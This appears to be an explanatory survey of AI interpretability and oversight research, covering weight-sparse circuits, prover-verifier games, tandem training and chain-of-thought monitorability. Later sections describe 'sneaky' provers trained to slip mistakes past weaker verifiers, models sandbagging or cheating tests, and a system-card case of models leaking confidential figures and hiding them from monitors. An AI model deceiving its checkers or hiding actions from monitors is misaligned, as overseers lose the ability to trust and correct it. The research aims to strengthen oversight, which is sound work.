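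Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors get most of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, tensor cores provide about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, the blocks are almost all zeros, which the chip still has to move and multiply.

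A program can handle the nonzero weights individually on the slower part of the chip, but Gao and colleagues found this faster than dense computation only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. Some chips can skip zeros if every group of four weights contains at least two, but this at most doubles the speed. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, leaving less room for arithmetic. The researchers therefore think irregularly sparse networks can never be as efficient as dense ones.

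Training with sparse weights also wastes computation and memory. Computing the weight updates still requires multiplying dense matrices, even though most of the results are then discarded. The optimiser stores running statistics for every weight, including those at zero. Many neurons "die" during training, meaning that they stop activating, so the computation spent on them is wasted. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" and says that having to train new models is a downside the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

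More money alone would not remove the limit on model size, because Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as challenging in 2026. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for the same patterns in larger dense models. They don't expect to train frontier models with sparse weights.

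### Whether the explanation holds on other inputs

If researchers have understood a circuit correctly, they should be able to predict what the model does on inputs they did not use to find it. Gao and colleagues did this for a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one square bracket or two. A channel marks each opening bracket. One attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model treats the list as nested and writes two closing brackets.

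An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. A flat list with one opening bracket among 5 tokens has an average of 0.2, and so does a nested list with two among 10. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the unpruned model did. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists also misled dense models of similar capability, so the sparse circuit probably revealed a weakness that ordinary models share.

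This is good evidence for one circuit, but others are less clear. The node that carries the quotation type in the string circuit has much the same meaning across the training data, but some nodes have different meanings outside their task. In harder tasks, the sparse models still spread concepts over several nodes that also have other functions, although less than dense models do. How strongly a node activates can also carry information, such as nesting depth, so researchers have to explain its strength as well as when it is active. The bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplified form, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

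Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. If a node is irrelevant to a task, replacing its activation with one from a random piece of text should not hurt performance. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, makes these random replacements and also swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuits don't fully pass it, and in early experiments the random replacements alone were a much harder test than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because the unnatural activations it produces should usually hurt performance.

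Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives reasons to doubt pruned circuits. Drori trained similar models on simple English stories and confirmed that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a sentence about someone with a male name and "when" if the name was female. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. A sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.

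Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences because they used a rule that the model did not rely on.

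Part of the problem seems to be the model's normalisation step, which also undermined SoLU. Once pruning has removed most of the nodes, normalisation scales up the rest, so a faint signal can decide the answer. When Drori prevented this rescaling, the circuits became much larger, but not always more faithful. A commenter on the post offers another explanation, that pruning may remove important nodes whose effects cancel out, and recommends ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes instead.

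These results count more against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also set ablated nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Still, the 16-fold figure depends on a program that searches many circuits for a small one with a low loss. A circuit's success is weaker evidence when it was found by such a search than when a researcher proposed it in advance. Drori recommends repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models with a more faithful pruning method.

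*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with other kinds of simplification. The researchers trained transformers on sequences of balanced brackets and on computer code, then simplified the models' internal representations. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on familiar data but diverged on new bracket structures, deeper nesting and unfamiliar programming languages. Some did worse than the original and others did better, so a simplified version's performance isn't a reliable lower limit on what the full model can do. Weight-sparse training avoids part of this problem because researchers can inspect the weights that the model actually uses, but a pruned circuit is still a simplification of that model.

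### Explaining individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning. They set one MLP weight to zero, find the tokens where this changes the model's predictions most, and ask a language model to write a short Python function that identifies such tokens. For one weight, the function checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

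To test a function, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function applies. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this brings back. They also calculate the inverse, which is the share that returns when they restore the weight everywhere else. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only where its function applies leaves an increase of 0.00004, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00038, the inverse is 0.05, and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens, which rules out functions that apply almost everywhere.

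The table gives first the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the function, then the percentage that passed reliably across ten samples of new text. The first sparse model comes from Gao and colleagues and the two story models come from Drori. Pythia-70m is a small, ordinary language model.

| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
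| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one had about six times the dense one's share of reliably interpretable weights. Most of the weights that seemed interpretable in the dense models did not reliably pass tests on new text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

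Some explanations are more detailed than a description of a whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. Other weights depend on context. For a weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on earlier tokens. Letting the function look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83.

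Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of these may have explanations that are hard to write as short Python functions, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The percentages also varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the functions, though the tested models stayed in the same order. The test only shows when a weight matters, so a weight can pass even if its role in the computation is unclear. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable if we count the zeros, but this is true of any network with enough zeros.

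### Ways around the cost

Since sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and every MLP. They also ran the early layers of one model, passed the activations through a bridge to the later layers of the other, and trained these mixtures to match the dense model's predictions.

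In one test, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quotation channel as if the mark were single, and used a bridge to translate this change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that flags lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while", which should end in a colon. This also had the expected effect on the dense model, but it was weaker. The researchers call these results preliminary, and suggest that bridges could be practical for a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

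*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) works directly from the dense model's weights, approximating each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B then connects to few inputs and few outputs, and researchers can search for circuits among these units. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, the model's loss was 3.90. Adjusting the values of the nonzero weights reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch, also with 26.8 million nonzero weights, reached 3.45.

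The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, while training the sparse model took 2.9 billion. This comparison leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but that training is already done when a developer wants to understand an existing model.

The decomposed model's circuits also did better when tested. On two of four tasks, the two approaches gave broadly similar results. On the other two, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary for the tasks. However, about a third of that model's weights were nonzero and its activations had no sparsity limit, so this is weak evidence about networks with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. When Yan and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, they again found circuits with fewer edges than the alternatives gave, but they replaced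 only one of the model's matrices.

Developers can also make a finished model sparser by training it further. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention, so that each head uses fewer tokens. On two tasks, only about 40–50% of GPT-2's most important attention heads were also among the most important in the sparse version. The paper treats this reorganisation as intended. That is fine for a developer who will deploy the sparse version, but an explanation of that version may not apply to the original.

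*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) enforces sparse activations more strictly than SoLU. It trains a five-layer model on children's stories and allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active for a given token. The others are exactly zero, so normalisation has no faint signals to amplify. A language model described what activates each neuron, then used the description to predict whether new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

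The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss. From 35 models of varying width and sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing active neurons from 64 to 8 requires MLPs about 2.3 times as wide. This would be a modest increase if it held for large models, but all 35 were small and trained on the same simple stories. The method also leaves the weights dense, so each neuron can still read from and write to every channel.

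## Training solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Researchers can't yet interpret the weights of the strongest language models, but they can check what those models write if it is legible. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its writing less legible. They tried to preserve legibility by training the model to write solutions that a much smaller model could verify.

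### What reward for correct answers does to a solution

The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and the model's reward depended only on this comparison. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right.

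Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors solutions from different stages of training and 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong solutions from the start of training, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later stages. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

Newer models show a similar but weaker pattern. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, cut them off at various points and had two small models finish them. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in how much its reasoning helped the small models. Overall, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in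 helpfulness, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow. The test used only reasoning that had led to a correct answer, so it didn't measure whether the small models would have noticed a mistake.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solves the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark while planning in an algebraic shorthand that it invented.

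### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy builds on a game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). A strong network, the prover, sees a yes-or-no problem and sends a message about it to a weaker network, the verifier, which then answers. Unlike the proof tools in earlier sections, this verifier is itself a trained network. The verifier earns reward for the right answer, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. So the prover helps the verifier when the right answer is "yes" and misleads it when the right answer is "no". This gives the verifier a reason to rely only on messages it can check.

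Anil and colleagues compare eight arrangements and find that the outcome depends on which network commits to its strategy first. If the verifier already has the problem when it chooses its strategy, its best strategy is to output the answer, and it never learns to check anything. If the prover commits first, any informative message would help the verifier reject false claims, so the prover's best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing.

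The game works if the verifier commits to a strategy before it receives the problem and the prover then responds as well as it can. A stable outcome of such a game is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues prove that these equilibria are exactly the protocols in which some prover can get every true "yes" accepted and no prover can get a false "yes" accepted. Finding such an equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so they updated the two networks alternately instead. Alternating updates can also get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages.

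In one of their tests, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a small plus sign, and the verifier had to determine the colour of the plus. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it needed coordinates from the prover. The prover learned to point to a plus of the colour it was arguing for or, if there was none, to the patch that looked most like one. The researchers then froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier accepted almost none of the false claims, whereas one trained with an always-helpful prover accepted all of them.

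### Completeness, soundness and two roles

In the 2024 version, the prover has to find the answer as well as argue for it. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z is right and 0 otherwise. The completeness and soundness conditions that Kirchner and colleagues set are then:

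- Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same model family, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

They prove that the verifier-first equilibria satisfy both conditions if the provers can produce any solution. Real language models are more limited, and training may not find an equilibrium. The definition of "correct" also depends only on the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct.

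Training alternates between the verifier and the prover, which use separate halves of the training problems. In each round, the verifier first learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. The prover is a single language model whose prompt assigns it either the helpful or the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it should hide a mistake that changes the answer. Both networks return to their original weights after each round, and only the collected solutions carry over.

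For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score to get V′. The reward is then

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role,
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not fit the role,
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

Suppose the problem is how much change Ana gets from $10 after buying three pens at $2 each. The prover writes four solutions, two with the right answer of $4 and two with wrong answers. The solutions' scores can be below 0 or above 1, and here they average 0.5.

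| Solution | Answer | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D | Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the convincing right solution A earns the most reward, but the wrong solution B is penalized less than the right but unconvincing solution C. Kirchner and colleagues chose this ordering because they found that training worked better when being convincing took priority over being right.

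They also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving a solution the verifier's score if it fitted the role and −2 if it did not. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon developed different styles, and a tiny network could easily tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. With the reward in the table, the tiny network could tell the roles apart at the end of the first round, but by the last round it did no better than chance.

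### How much accuracy legibility cost in 2024

The main experiment used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Over the training rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's, although it solved many more problems.

The model trained to write checkable solutions still solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60% for the first and 80% for the second. This gap of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax.

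The human results come from 75 contractors and nearly 16,000 judgements. The researchers dropped four contractors who did no better than chance. In each round, they also dropped about a third of the problems because these had only right or only wrong solutions to show, so the mix of problems may have differed somewhat between models. The most encouraging result is that training with the small verifier helped people at all, since nobody had trained the prover on human judgements.

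The 20-point gap is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by training for legibility, because it compares one model from each training method rather than each method's full Pareto front. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. The problems were also easy, with fairly standard solutions, and the result is more than two years old, so it is not a good estimate of the loss for current models on hard mathematics.

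The method also depends on the difference in size between prover and verifier. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover produced inaccurate solutions padded with empty phrases about introducing "useful notations". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds.

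Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't do the checking, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If the size limits are real, developers would need to find a suitable verifier for each new model. No one knows where a person would fall on this scale.

### The sneaky prover improves too

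Early in training, the sneaky prover's solutions contained several obvious mistakes or made no sense. Later solutions could contain just one mistake. In one example, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The result is four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate's share comes to $100 instead of $75.

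To measure this change, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. In later rounds, the worst portion of each solution still scored very low but the average portion scored higher, so the mistakes had become more isolated.

The evidence that people also found these mistakes harder to spot is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice should have improved their accuracy. The larger study didn't include sneaky solutions.

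The verifiers became harder to fool. In separate tests, the researchers trained new provers only to attack them, using three different rewards. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round four.

This method produces a model trained partly to deceive its checker, because the helpful and sneaky provers share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that find errors, which seems sensible. But a developer who only wants the helpful prover might do better to train the two roles in separate networks, though this would mean training two provers instead of one.

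Sneaky solutions may also be necessary for legibility. In another experiment, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but human accuracy did not change significantly. That result also comes from the flawed pilot study.

### Training a separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might overstate the legibility tax because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to convince the reader. They proposed letting one model reason without having to be readable, then training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

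Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A "faithful" translator rewrites the solver's solutions while keeping the same final answers, and a "sneaky" translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. They trained the verifier on both. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the faithful translation whenever its answer is right, so the translator is no longer penalized for the solver's mistakes.

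The solver and translators were Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The accuracy figures can't establish that the legibility tax has vanished, although it seems to have. The faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, regardless of the text before the answer.

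The tax has therefore gone only if the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not run a human study. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and they publish one example. In it, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The solver correctly computes 42 × 3 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation gives 42 and 126, then ends with "168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translation gives the same two numbers but ends with "126".

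The faithful version is certainly shorter, but it leaves out the very step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. Readers can tell which version is right only if they do the addition themselves. "Faithful" here means that the final answers match, and the translation may omit or replace any of the reasoning. (Whether the solver's own text shows how it really reached its answer is a different question, which the next section takes up.)

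The translator also has to present the 43% of answers that the solver gets wrong. In the theoretical game, it gets more reward when it makes the verifier accept these too. The reward used in training is meant to prevent this by counting V′ against the translator when the solver's answer is wrong. But a translation with a below-average score loses a flat 2 points, while an above-average one loses at most about 1.7, because the scores are standardised within groups of four. The translator is therefore still better off making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

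The ordinary game may also have done unusually badly in this comparison. It reached only about two fifths of the solver's accuracy, compared with three quarters in the 2024 experiment. Kim and Lee's version used different models and training methods from that experiment, and they stopped it in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Its prover also had to write a checkable solution straight away, while the new system could first reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the gap between the two systems.

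Separating the two jobs still seems like a good idea because it lets the solver keep its accuracy. A convincing test would allow an ordinary prover the same amount of reasoning, then ask people to judge correct and incorrect solutions from both systems.

### Solutions that a weaker model can continue

In tandem training, the weaker model helps write the solution instead of checking it. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, call a solution intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without spoiling the result. During training, a strong "senior" model and a frozen "junior" model write each solution together, with a coin flip determining which of them writes each word. Training then makes the senior more likely to produce solutions that ended in a correct answer. If the senior writes in a way the junior can't continue,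 the pair will tend to fail.

West and colleagues tested this on grade-school maths with versions of Llama-2-7b. The senior had trained on solutions that repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation that the junior did not use. The share of the senior's solutions with these brackets fell from 99% to 0% within 20 training updates. When the researchers trained the senior alone with the same reinforcement learning method, the share stayed at 99%, so the junior caused the change. With juniors prompted in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched to the junior's language.

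In the main experiment, accuracy fell from 39% to 33% by the time the brackets disappeared and later settled at around 30%, though they describe it as remaining high. The junior's accuracy was 24%. Much of the loss probably came from the crude learning method, since training the senior alone also lowered accuracy, from 40% to 34%. A tuned version that also learned from failed solutions removed the brackets while keeping accuracy at around 40%.

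The senior stopped using the brackets, which shows that it adapted to its partner but not that its solutions became easier to check. The brackets cleanly restated every calculation, which could even help a checker. West and colleagues had no human judges, so they did not measure whether people found the solutions easier to check.

Jiao and colleagues applied the method to competition maths with a more recent model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior, made before training. During testing, the two models took turns writing whole lines. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four benchmarks. "Strong anchoring" is ordinary reinforcement learning with a large penalty for moving away from the original model.

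| Training | Senior alone | Taking turns with junior | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3% |
| Strong anchoring | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8% |

Tandem training barely reduced accuracy here, while anchoring reduced it by more than 5 points. The tandem senior's words were also slightly easier for the junior to predict than the ordinary senior's. Tandem training took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8. The scores have standard errors of about 2 points, so the 2.3-point advantage when the models take turns is modest.

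Jiao and colleagues point out that success in these tests doesn't prove that the junior understands the senior, because the two might divide the work, correct each other's mistakes or reason partly independently. Tandem training also has no sneaky role, and neither experiment tested whether the junior could recognise a wrong solution. A junior that could readily continue a flawed argument would be a good partner for a flawed senior but a poor checker of its work. Tandem training therefore has a smaller measured loss in capability than the prover-verifier game, but much weaker evidence that it helps a checker tell right solutions from wrong ones.

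### Letting the checker ask questions

In the games described so far, the prover writes one solution and the verifier can't reply. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In complexity theory, this makes a large difference. With a single message, a fast verifier can check problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. If it can also ask questions and make random choices, it can check everything in PSPACE, the set of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. With two provers who can't communicate, it can check even more, because it can cross-examine them.

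In one test, the verifier must decide whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) have the same structure. One strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while the single-message version brought no improvement because the verifier couldn't ask for a match.

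The other test was closer to practical work. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its description. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The versions with questions were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. However, the lone verifier rejected too many programs because it was trained only on cases it had judged correctly. Its accuracy rose considerably when Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this problem, so the original comparison probably overstates the benefit of questions.

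They also prove that when they relax some of the single-message game's original restrictions, its equilibria no longer match reliable protocols, whereas those of their own game do. But they stress that the theory's guarantees don't apply to trained networks, and that the method should not yet count as ensuring safety. They share the worry about sneaky provers, since their games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and it might become better at misleading people as a result.

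A hand-written verifier avoids some of these problems. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues train to convince a fixed verification program. The program must be sound against every possible prover, so a more persuasive model can't get it to accept a wrong answer. The method only works on tasks for which someone can write such a program.

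Zhang and colleagues consider a human verifier who makes mistakes. In their example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule, such as that no speaker has two talks at once, instead of reading a long argument that the schedule works. Suppose every bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of its requirements. Then a bad schedule has at most a 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, chance of passing 29 random checks. But if the organiser wrongly judges a requirement broken in 1% of checks, a good schedule has a 0.99²⁹, or about 75%, chance of passing all 29. More checks catch more bad schedules but also reject more good ones. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which many small checks keep both kinds of error within their targets, while one large check requiring the same effort would not.

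The researchers also ran simulations in which a second language model replaced the human. They used the procedure from *Trust but Verify* (2026), where the verifier can accept an answer, reject it or challenge one of the claims behind it. On difficult science and general-knowledge questions, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the prover to defend wrong answers, the verifier rejected most of them. Neither model had been trained for these exchanges, and no person took part, so the simulations don't measure how often a tired human would make mistakes.

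## Training reasoning that a monitor can use

A legible solution helps a reader judge whether an answer is right, but it may leave out why the model gave that answer. Suppose a model is more likely to give a diagnosis because the patient suggested it. Its reasoning might list plausible symptoms and never mention the suggestion. When a model acts on its own, for example by changing a company's code, developers need to know what influenced it as well as what it did.

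Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a second model, the monitor, can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a stronger monitor can predict more from the same text.

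*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a chain of thought can fail a monitor. It may lack the relevant information, which makes it unfaithful, or contain it in a form the monitor can't understand, which makes it illegible. ("Legible" here means only that a reader can follow the text. Kirchner and colleagues use the word differently.) A chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful for a monitor to use it. A model doing long multiplication may omit the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

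### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's test suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can measure directly, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

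The score combines two kinds of success:

g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate).

The true positive rate, also called recall, is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property. The true negative rate is how often it clears a case that doesn't. The score is the product of the two rates, so it is 1 × 0 = 0 for a monitor that flags everything and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for one that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work.

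Intervention tests need an extra step because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. The researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. The total effect is the difference in how often the hinted answer appears. If a hint raises that rate from 20% to 60%, the total effect is 40 percentage points, so the hint explains at most 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of the hinted answers. The metric uses this ratio because a monitor can't be expected to find an influence on the rest.

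Guan and colleagues later found a flaw in this procedure. They had kept every problem with a positive measured effect, but a hint that does nothing will still seem to have a positive effect about half the time. The monitor then loses points for missing an influence that doesn't exist. On a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), this caused an apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run. The corrected method uses 60% of the runs to select problems with a clearly positive effect and calculates the score from the other 40%. From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, too few to report a score, so the drop was an artefact.

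### Smaller models that reason for longer

OpenAI's monitors did much better in almost every setting when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the leading models tested were fairly easy to monitor, although scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

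To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred, then gave them the same reinforcement learning. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor.

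The small model needs more inference compute (computation while the model is in use) because it writes much more. A developer who used the same extra compute for longer reasoning from the large model would get slightly better answers but less monitorability. OpenAI calls this trade-off a monitorability tax and suggests that developers may have to accept it when the stakes are high. The estimate is rough, since OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests were also in the same fields as the training, namely maths, science and coding.

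Ordinary reinforcement learning can raise monitorability without targeting it. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. A plausible reason is that rewarding good answers favours reasoning that helps produce them, and a monitor can use that reasoning to predict some of what the model will do. In a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, rewarding correct answers made solutions unreadable, but the readers had to find mistakes in the maths. A monitor often only has to notice that the model used a hint or planned to cheat, so the findings may not conflict. OpenAI's two runs don't show what much longer training would do.

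Developers can get more information from a model by asking a follow-up question, such as whether it made meaningful use of a hint. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this helped monitors most when the original reasoning was short. The monitors also gained more from the reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up than from the answer it gave the user.

### What the tests can miss

OpenAI acknowledges that each test covers only one aspect of reasoning, that the situations may be unrealistic, and that models may recognise them as tests. A test of whether a monitor can detect cheating also needs examples of cheating, which are harder to get from better-behaved models. Tests that don't require misbehaviour still work on those models, but nobody knows how well they predict whether a monitor would catch a real failure.

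The score can also change for reasons that have little to do with the model's openness. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaked confidential figures. Monitors that saw only actions caught Astra more often because it hid the figures less skilfully, though OpenAI notes that it was no less intent on hiding them. In another test, most of the monitor's misses were disagreements with the grader, for example about which file operations required the user's permission.

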